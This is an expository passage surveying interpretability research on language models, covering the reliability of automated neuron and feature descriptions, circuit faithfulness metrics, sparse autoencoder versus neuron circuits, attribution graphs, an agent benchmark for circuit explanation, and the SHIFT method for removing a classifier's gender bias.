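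van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether the same feature gets the same score when researchers change details that shouldn't matter. They scored about 250 features per experiment from Pythia-160M and a larger model, Apertus-8B. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. Their four metrics were the original correlation (which they call simulation), detection, fuzzing, and purity, which measures whether a feature's high activations are exclusive to one concept.

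They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes across conditions. An ICC of 1 means that all the differences in scores come from the features, and the researchers interpret anything below 0.5 as poor. When they drew a new sample of examples from the same texts, they obtained:

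| Metric | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Purity | −0.01 | −0.08 |

ICC values around zero mean that a feature's score on one draw barely predicts its score on the next. For three of the four metrics, the ten highest-scoring features from two draws overlapped no more than two random lists would. Averaging scores across draws helps if the ICC is above zero. With an ICC of 0.18, researchers would need to average about 14 draws to reach 0.75, the level van der Ben and colleagues count as good.

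Rewording a description affected simulation and detection scores much less than fuzzing scores. The ICCs were between 0.82 and 0.93 for simulation and detection but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing, so fuzzing partly measures the description's wording. This is a concern for Heap and colleagues' study, which relied mainly on fuzzing. But they also used detection, and they compared averages, which are more stable than the scores of single features. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four very different collections of text.

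For the same reason, the study doesn't cast doubt on a large average difference between features and neurons. If a new draw typically changes a unit's score by 0.2, the average over 150 units is typically off by only about 0.016, assuming the errors are independent. Van der Ben and colleagues tested only features, and a low ICC partly reflects how similar the features' true scores were. A sample of both neurons and features would probably have more variance between units and a higher ICC. Comparisons between types of SAE are much more vulnerable to the random draw. On Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

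Score changes need more careful interpretation when the texts change, because a unit can actually behave differently on different material. For example, the neuron that responds to citations and Korean could score high as a citation detector on academic papers and low on Korean news. But van der Ben and colleagues also found unstable scores between two general collections of web text, which they attribute to chance in the choice of examples.

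### What makes a label worth believing

Automated scores give the least support to individual labels, which circuit explanations depend on. An average score can show that features tend to have better descriptions than neurons, even though the score for a single feature in a circuit would change with another sample. Researchers should test each label that an explanation depends on with several samples, including texts that activate the unit weakly and texts of the kind the circuit processes.

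Anyone evaluating a description should also compare it with a simpler label. For the feature in the random network, "fires on the word *tasks*" would probably predict the activations better than the longer description about jobs and responsibilities. The longer description is more interesting and may convince more readers, but its additional claims are wrong. An abstract label is credible only if it predicts something that a list of tokens doesn't, such as activity on synonyms that the model writing the description never saw.

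*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies a stricter standard to the GPT-2 XL descriptions that Bills and colleagues published. If a neuron represents the concept in its description, it should fire on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. Changing its activation should also change how the model handles that concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts described.

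## Do the more readable circuits match the model better?

A circuit can have accurate labels on all its units and still account for little of what the model does. Researchers measure how much it accounts for by ablating everything outside the circuit and testing how well the model still performs. Feature circuits did better than neuron circuits in early tests of this kind, but the gap has shrunk as methods for finding neuron circuits have improved.

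### Scoring a circuit

The usual score, in the form that Marks and colleagues use, is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's average performance on a set of test sentences. For subject-verb agreement, it could be the log probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. The three terms come from running the model in three conditions:

- m(M) is the performance of the full model.
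- m(C) is the performance when every node outside the circuit C is fixed at its average activation.
- m(∅) is the performance when every node is fixed at its average, so that the circuit is empty.

The averages still contain what the agreement sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. Subtracting m(∅) excludes from the circuit's score the performance that the model reaches from this shared information alone.

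Suppose m(M) is 3.0, m(∅) is 0.5 and m(C) is 1.025. The faithfulness is (1.025 − 0.5) ÷ (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.21. Because m is a difference between log probabilities, exponentiating it gives the ratio of the two verbs' probabilities. The full model gives the correct verb about 20 times the probability of the wrong one. With only the circuit intact, the ratio is about 2.8, and with the empty circuit it is about 1.6.

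The ideal score is 1, but a circuit can score higher. Some nodes push the model towards the wrong verb, so a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model. If m(C) were 3.5, the faithfulness would be 1.2, and the circuit would match the model less closely than one that scored 1.

Because the formula ignores the units' labels, relabelling every node would leave the score of 0.21 unchanged.

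Marks and colleagues test whether a circuit is complete by ablating it, keeping the rest of the model, and applying the same formula. The ideal score is 0, because the rest of the model shouldn't be able to do the task. Suppose two units both encode whether the subject is singular or plural, and either is enough for the task. A circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but the rest of the model also scores 1, which shows that the circuit is missing a unit.

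*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested sets of attention heads in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. One comparison set preserved much of the model's accuracy when the researchers zeroed all other heads, but ablating that set did much less damage than ablating the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that a high score under zero ablation can reflect redundancy or the removal of interfering heads.

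Redundant units are also hard to find, because a backup may do little until the main unit is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked attention heads in GPT-2 Small by how likely they were to be backups in the circuit for completing sentences with names. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value. Taking joint ablations into account raised the AUROC to between 0.94 and 0.97. Marks and colleagues estimate each node's indirect effect separately, so their method could miss backups too.

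*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures minimality as the fraction of the model's connections that the circuit keeps. Without some limit on size, the full model would satisfy the other two criteria, since it has a faithfulness of 1 and leaves nothing outside it. Size also matters for plausibility, because nobody can read an explanation with thousands of units. Researchers therefore usually compare features and neurons by how many units each kind of circuit needs to reach a given faithfulness.

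### Feature circuits in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues made this comparison on four types of sentence. In the simplest, the verb directly follows a subject such as "The parents". In the other three, the verb is inside a relative clause, separated from its subject by a relative clause, or separated from its subject by a prepositional phrase. For both features and neurons, the researchers varied the threshold for including a node and tested the resulting circuits on sentences they hadn't used to find them.

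Fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Features also did better on the completeness test, where ablating a few of them eliminated the model's performance. Getting the same result with neurons required ablating hundreds.

The first comparison is less even than it looks, because the feature circuits include SAE errors as nodes. In Pythia-70M, each error is a vector of 512 numbers but counts as one node. Ten error nodes, none of which has a description, can thus carry as many numbers as 5,120 neurons. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that comparing errors with neurons is unfair, so they also tested feature circuits without errors. Removing the errors in the attention and MLP blocks did limited damage, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit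 could reach.

This objection applies less to the completeness result, since ablating a few features was enough even when the researchers left all the errors in place. But the result doesn't show that the model uses fewer parts than the neuron circuits suggest, because ablating one feature can slightly change many neurons.

The measurement also leaves out the first two of the model's six layers (layers 0 and 1). Units there tend to respond to specific tokens, and the test sentences contain different words from the sentences used to find the circuits. Marks and colleagues therefore ablated nodes only from layer 2 onwards, so both kinds of circuit received the output of the first two layers intact. The scores don't show whether either kind correctly describes how the model first recognises that a noun is plural.

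### The annotated circuit

Marks and colleagues labelled a circuit for agreement across a relative clause and presented it as an interpretable algorithm with two pathways. The circuit has 86 nodes, some of which are SAE errors. Its faithfulness is 0.21, so with the circuit alone, the model retains only about a fifth of the performance that depends on the individual sentence.

This seems to conflict with the finding that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the performance. The likely reason is that the finding is an average over the four sentence types, and a relative clause makes agreement harder. A lower threshold would have given a more faithful circuit, but with more nodes to annotate.

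A score of 0.21 doesn't show that the two pathways are wrong. A random 86 of Pythia-70M's hundreds of thousands of features would presumably score close to 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran this kind of check on 75 circuits, and each ranked above all 100 random sets of the same size. The annotated circuit also shares over 85% of its features with the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, which is some evidence that those features have a general role.

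The low score means that much of the model's performance on these sentences depends on nodes outside the diagram. A reader who finds the two pathways convincing may assume that they are the full explanation, since the labels and arrows don't show that anything is missing.

### How much the features leave out

SAE errors limit feature circuits in general, and researchers often measure their cost by the loss recovered. They run the model with a layer's activations replaced by the SAE's reconstruction, without the error, then compare the rise in loss with the rise caused by setting the activations to zero:

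loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the main dictionary recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP layer provides. The other 21% depends on something the features don't capture. Marks and colleagues' SAEs recovered between 88% and 99% at different places in Pythia-70M.

These percentages can make the features look more complete than they are. In the residual stream at layer 2, the SAE recovers 94% of the loss, but the model's loss still rises by 0.55, which typically lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 42%. The percentage is high because it is measured against setting the activations to zero, which does far more damage. If 0.55 is the remaining 6%, setting them to zero raises the loss by about 9.2, and almost any reconstruction would look good in comparison.

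The share of variance an SAE explains is no better a guide to how well the SAE matches the model. For the MLP block in layer 2, the SAE explains 99% of the variance in the activations but recovers only 88% of the loss.

A feature circuit can include the errors as nodes without descriptions, or omit them and lose some of the model's performance. Neuron circuits don't have this problem, because a layer's neurons make up its whole activation vector.

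### Smaller neuron circuits

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement experiment and concluded that neurons can form circuits as small and as faithful as features can. They used the same four sentence types and the same measures. They used 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 to test it. Their results differ from those of Marks and colleagues for up to three reasons.

The first is the choice of neurons. Marks and colleagues used coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention and MLP block outputs, while Arora and colleagues used the values inside the MLP block, after the nonlinear function. This choice accounts for the hundredfold difference in circuit size between the two kinds of MLP coordinate, since Arora and colleagues tested both on the same model with the same attribution method. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits.

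Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by estimating each neuron's importance with a different method, called RelP. Marks and colleagues averaged the slope of m at ten points, which takes ten backward passes through the network and can be imprecise in deep models. RelP takes only one backward pass. It replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input. For instance, the nonlinear function in Llama's MLP blocks multiplies each number x by a factor that depends on x. RelP keeps that factor fixed at its current value, so the function becomes multiplication by a constant.

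The method also needs a correction where the network multiplies two varying numbers. Suppose a = 3 and b = 4, so their product is 12. The slope with respect to a is 4, so a gets a score of 3 × 4 = 12. b also gets 12, so the scores add up to twice the product. RelP halves them to 6 each. Without this step, a path's importance would double at every MLP block the path passed through. RelP affects only which neurons the researchers choose, because they test the resulting circuits on the original model.

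With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. According to the paper's abstract, a circuit of roughly 100 neurons is enough to control the model's behaviour.

Third, Arora and colleagues used a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is over a hundred times the size of Pythia-70M. They suggest that newer MLP designs may favour sparse activity, so the same kind of neurons in Pythia-70M might not have formed such small circuits. Their SAEs also had eight features per coordinate instead of 64. This ratio probably isn't the explanation, because they found similar results in two Gemma models, and quadrupling the dictionary size in one of them made little difference.

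Arora and colleagues' result undermines the claim that feature circuits are more faithful than neuron circuits of the same size. But a circuit made only of MLP neurons leaves out the attention blocks, which move information from the subject to the position before the verb. Marks and colleagues' diagram includes this part of the mechanism.

### Were these neurons easy to describe?

Many neurons in the small circuits have descriptions that don't help explain agreement. Arora and colleagues list the most important neurons in a 500-neuron circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", with descriptions generated automatically by Choi and colleagues' method. Each neuron has one description for positive activations and one for negative activations. Some descriptions are clearly relevant, such as "they" and other plural pronouns, but others refer to the word "Times", Chinese names,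 or counts of sisters.

Some of the neurons with strange labels may have a relevant meaning that their labels miss. One neuron that is important at the subject's position has a label about the token "podem", which is Portuguese for "they can". Arora and colleagues looked at the neuron's strongest examples and found that it responds negatively to plural subjects in English and, less cleanly, positively to plural verb forms in Spanish and Portuguese. They found another neuron that responds to plural nouns in several languages, although its automatic label mentions "qualities or categories".

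The researchers analysed five of these neurons in detail, and all five have some connection to grammar. This shows that a patient expert can understand some of the neurons better than their labels suggest. But we can infer little about the other neurons in the circuit from these five, which the researchers considered most important and which may not be typical.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked a Llama model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons, from which they selected 23 (about 9%) with "particularly meaningful descriptions". These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the Texas group, for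 example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

This experiment tests the descriptions as well as the list, so it is better evidence for the explanation than a faithfulness score. But the diagram leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. Like Marks and colleagues, the researchers had to choose between a readable circuit and one that included most of what mattered.

The number of connections is another obstacle. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons for agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

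### Models trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to train the model so that its own units form readable circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had few connections. This constraint gives a model less opportunity to spread one concept over many neurons.

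The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer. On average, circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Ablating these circuits severely damaged the models' performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

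The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 connections, and the model completes the task almost perfectly with it. It works in two steps:

1. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

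A reader can follow this whole explanation, and it contains no error terms. Gao and colleagues also changed the activations of individual nodes to check their descriptions.

Another of their circuits averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text to determine whether the model should close one list or two. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average, causing the model to treat a nested list as a single list. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers would have had no reason to expect the error if their description of the averaging step had been wrong.

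However, these circuits are a best case. Gao and colleagues chose three for close study because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The bracket circuit is also more complex than its diagram, which leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, so the method can't produce competitive large models.

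The sparse models also weaken the assumption that readable circuits need monosemantic units. Even in the string-closing circuit, some nodes have more than one meaning on general Python code. The explanation is still clear because each node has few connections and an identifiable role in the task. Concepts are more spread out in the circuits for harder tasks, and the researchers don't know whether this would also be true in larger sparse models.

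### How the ablation method changes the score

All these scores depend on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared methods on several published circuits, including the one that completes the sentence about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues had reported that this circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the correct name.

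Small changes to the ablation method changed this figure a lot. Scores rose when Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole attention heads. Scores fell when they ablated at every token instead of only where the circuit didn't specify a head. Replacing activations with those from another sentence, instead of with an average, also tended to lower scores. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis had a median well over 100%.

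The score also depends on the formula. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's preference by the full model's without subtracting the empty circuit's performance. With the invented values from earlier, this would give 1.025 ÷ 3.0, or 34%, instead of 21%. The empty circuit would score 17%.

An average can also hide failures on individual sentences. Suppose the full model scores 3.0 on each of two sentences and the empty circuit scores 0.5. If the circuit scores 5.5 on one sentence and 0.5 on the other, its average is 3.0, so its faithfulness is 1, a perfect score. Yet it overshoots the model by 2.5 on the first sentence and only matches the empty circuit on the second. Miller and colleagues found wide variation of this kind and recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

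Methods disagree partly because they test different claims. If researchers set activations to zero, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. If they use averages over similar sentences, the model already has that information, and the circuit only has to determine which name it produces. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a Tracr model, whose program is known. One connection carried only token positions, which were the same for every input, so it belonged in the circuit under zero ablation but not when the replacement values came from another input.

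In the study of agreement, Marks and colleagues ablate with averages taken over agreement sentences, so their score of 0.21 covers only the choice between singular and plural. In the study of sparse models, Gao and colleagues take averages over general Python code, which gives the model no information about the kind of task. Their circuits pass a harder test in this respect, though the researchers still consider mean ablation an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

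More recent studies suggest that small circuits are especially sensitive to the testing method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits by replacing activations with those from an altered prompt, then tested some of them with average activations instead. On a Python documentation task, circuits from two models scored 0.00, while one from a third model scored 0.92. Circuits that withstood a change of method generally kept most of the model's connections. This is a problem for readable explanations, because the circuits people can read leave out most of the model.

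The ablation method doesn't always affect the result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating a few attention heads by any of three methods made the model return to ordinary addition on every test item. Comparisons within a study can also be more stable than the scores themselves. When Arora and colleagues set activations to zero instead of their averages, the neurons inside the MLP block still formed the smallest circuits.

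### Plausible and faithful circuits

The results so far don't show that circuits with more readable units match the model better. Features had a large advantage over neurons in Pythia-70M, but better-chosen neurons did as well as features in Llama. The clearest conflict is between readability and size. Researchers in both studies left out much of what the model used so that they could present an explanation.

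The table gives a real example of each combination of plausibility and faithfulness. None of these studies had people rate whole circuits, so the rows reflect how easily a reader can follow the units and their connections. The studies also used different models and ablation methods, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

| | Higher faithfulness | Lower faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| **More plausible** | Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit: 12 nodes with clear roles, almost perfect performance | Marks and colleagues' annotated agreement circuit: 86 nodes in two clear pathways, faithfulness 0.21 |
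| **Less plausible** | Arora and colleagues' agreement circuits: about 200 neurons, many with unhelpful labels, nearly perfect scores | Marks and colleagues' neuron circuits with fewer than about 1,500 neurons: units with low ratings, less than half of the performance |

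## Judging and using a whole circuit explanation

A reader can accept every label in a circuit explanation and still doubt the account of how the units work together.

### How researchers write an attribution graph

Anthropic's attribution graphs are among the most detailed explanations of this kind. Each describes how a language model chose one token after one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". According to the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside these two steps.

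Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to imitate the model's MLP blocks. An SAE reconstructs an activation vector, while a transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP blocks.
2. For the prompt under study, they add the transcoder's errors back in and fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on earlier ones) at their original values. The resulting replacement model gives exactly the original output.
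3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones, and draw these contributions as arrows.
4. They keep the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained.
5. They label the remaining features by hand and gather those with similar roles into groups called supernodes.
6. They suppress or activate groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

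With the attention patterns fixed, the contributions in step 3 simply add up:

input to feature t = Σ a_s × w_st

Here a_s is the activation of an earlier feature s, and w_st is the weight from s to t. Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature, and a feature for the word "state" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.25. The two features contribute 2 and 0.5, so the Dallas feature accounts for 80% of the Texas feature's input.

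The attribution graph doesn't explain why the model attends to one token and not another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of the attention patterns. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs.

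### Where plausibility enters

The researchers' sense of what is plausible affects the labels and groups most directly. For example, a small 18-layer model correctly completes the acronym for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". Three of the active features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues put them in one group because the acronym only depends on the word beginning with D. They wanted to automate the grouping, but no method they tried produced all the groups they needed. They didn't measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to check this.

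Some of the grouped features are polysemantic. In the explanation of how the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one feature in the Michael Jordan group responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The researchers include such features if they share a relevant property with the rest of the group. This is reasonable, since the prompt doesn't mention synergy. But a defender of neuron circuits would make the same argument about the neuron that responds to citations and Korean, so feature circuits also rely on the prompt to determine what a unit means.

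Readers of the finished diagram also can't see how much it leaves out. For another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that features in the graph account for all the input to its important nodes. The score was 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27. The published diagrams are often simpler still, because they omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that detect arithmetic prompts. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how much of the behaviour these simplified diagrams explain.

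Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. Finding an insight satisfying partly means finding it plausible, so the published explanations have already been selected in part for plausibility. Readers could therefore easily overestimate how often the method works.

The tool can also make a mechanism look simpler than it is. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder on a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this path with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but if the original model strengthens its representation of Copenhagen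 layer by layer, the graph hides this.

### Testing the account by intervention

Interventions provide evidence that doesn't depend on whether a diagram looks sensible. In the Dallas example, the researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals, but barely affected the features for saying a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A reader could have predicted that answer from the diagram, and it would have been surprising if the Texas label had been wrong.

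Some successful interventions are less informative. The method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on earlier features match the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

An explanation can also sound plausible without enough evidence to support it. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path calculates the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 + 9 to get the last digit. Someone who saw only this result might have found that explanation very convincing. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into such patterns.

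The researchers also find things they didn't expect. Lindsey and colleagues thought that the model, when writing a rhyming couplet, would choose the rhyme at the end of the second line. Instead, features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break before that line. Changing these features altered the final word only when the change was made at the line break. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

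### Scoring explanations against known answers

Nobody has a correct explanation of Claude 3.5 Haiku's circuits to check proposed explanations against. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 84 small transformers whose circuits are known, in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* They used Tracr to convert programs into transformers, then trained these further to make their weights look more natural while keeping the same circuits. They used the original programs to describe the roles of 163 components, each an attention head or a whole MLP block.

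One of the networks calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "c, x, a", it gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Its MLP block detects each x, and an attention head calculates the running average. An explainer receives the circuit and some inputs and outputs, and must assign each component to one of five role categories, describe what the component does, and say what the whole network computes.

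The researchers also built an explainer, HYVE, which uses a language model to do this. HYVE examines a component, proposes a role for it, designs an intervention to test the proposal, and writes and runs the code. If the test refutes the proposal, HYVE tries another, up to three per component. Two language models then score each description as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and the lower score is used. On a sample of 68 descriptions, these scores agreed well with human judges' scores (Cohen's kappa = 0.76).

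| Language model | Correct role category | Description score | Correct task | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role categories are the easiest part to get right. Choosing the most common category every time would be right for 44% of components. Qwen3-Coder chose the right category for two-thirds of them, but its descriptions were mostly wrong. The best average description score, 0.59, is only a little above "partly right".

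A correct account of the task is weak evidence that an explainer understands the mechanism. On 31 of the networks, Khan and colleagues compared HYVE with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, both using the same language model. The two identified the task equally often, but Claude Code ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. It relied on observation in 12, and in the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. An explanation written that way could sound right but contain no information about the network's internals.

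### Why validation is still the obstacle

The stronger language models nearly always based their proposed roles on what they had observed. Human raters gave the three proprietary models an average of 1.94 out of 2 for this across 17 components. The models' tests of those proposals were weaker. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, scoring 1.71 out of 2, but nearly half of its code failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote much more reliable code but scored only 1.24 for its designs. Newer models will probably make fewer coding errors, but working code doesn't help if the test can't distinguish the proposed role from other possibilities.

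In one network that detects words typical of spam, the MLP block checks each token against a list of keywords. An explainer instead proposed that the block combines information from earlier tokens to detect patterns, and planned to test this by changing the block's activations at spam words and seeing whether performance fell. Performance should fall whichever description is correct, so the test could appear to confirm the wrong one. A better test would change only the earlier tokens and check whether the block's response to the current token changed.

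Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe this as confusing a component's causal relevance with its causal role. In their example from neuroscience, temporarily silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts the birds' singing, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The temporary silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, so its effect doesn't show what the region normally does. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state the operation they think a component performs, then predict which quantities an intervention should change and which should stay the same.

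Removing the validation stage from HYVE lowered its description scores by only 0.01 to 0.07. The full system's scores were also low, which suggests that its tests often fail to correct mistakes, rather than that validation hardly matters. If all three proposals for a component fail, HYVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. Khan and colleagues recommend showing failed and incomplete experiments to the people who review the results. Without that information, a reader can't distinguish a tested role from a guess, since both may sound sensible.

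The rankings didn't carry over to a naturally trained model. Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on a circuit of 10 components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini often described a component as causing the answer because its output already pointed towards that answer. Ten components are too few to rank the models reliably, but the result shows that convincing correlational evidence can mislead an explainer with good benchmark scores.

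### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even when an explanation has been well tested, competing explanations may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit in this network by removing everything outside it, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

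They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading had to be consistent, meaning that each gate's value had to follow from the gates before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network.

Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two inputs, each either 0 or 1. The activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we set the threshold at 1.5. We know the neuron's behaviour completely, but its label depends on the threshold we choose, and either label may fit with the other neurons in the circuit.

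Starting from an algorithm didn't solve the problem. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent their steps. To test a match, they copied the neurons' values from one input into the network's run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to match their steps to neurons.

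Many of these explanations may differ only in details that few readers would care about, such as an extra connection. Networks trained on several tasks at once also had fewer explanations, and large language models have many tasks. But the number grew rapidly with network size, from a median of 38 circuit readings with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

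In every reading, each neuron has exactly one meaning because the method assigns it a single logic gate. Clear labels therefore don't guarantee that an explanation is unique, and researchers may be able to reinterpret even a unit with one label. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choices to one either.

Whether it matters that several explanations can pass the same tests depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. Any of several explanations may likewise satisfy someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but not someone who wants to know which algorithm it really uses. People also tend to prefer a single coherent account, so a reader who sees one explanation that passes every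 test is unlikely to wonder how many others would have passed.

### Acting on a person's judgement

Marks and colleagues tested whether a feature circuit is good enough for practical use. They trained a classifier built on Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession. On a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%.

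Their method, SHIFT, lets a person correct the classifier without biographies that separate the two signals. The researchers found a circuit of 67 features behind the classifier's answers. They inspected each feature on general text, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. The table gives the results on the balanced set. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy.

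| Method | Profession accuracy | Match with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT: 55 features chosen by people | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then further training on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

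The researchers tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up, because they could interpret essentially none of them and so couldn't judge which to remove. Instead, they used the gender labels in the balanced set to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, and replaced those neurons' activations with their averages. The result was 41.5%, much worse than SHIFT's, even though this method used labels that weren't available to SHIFT.

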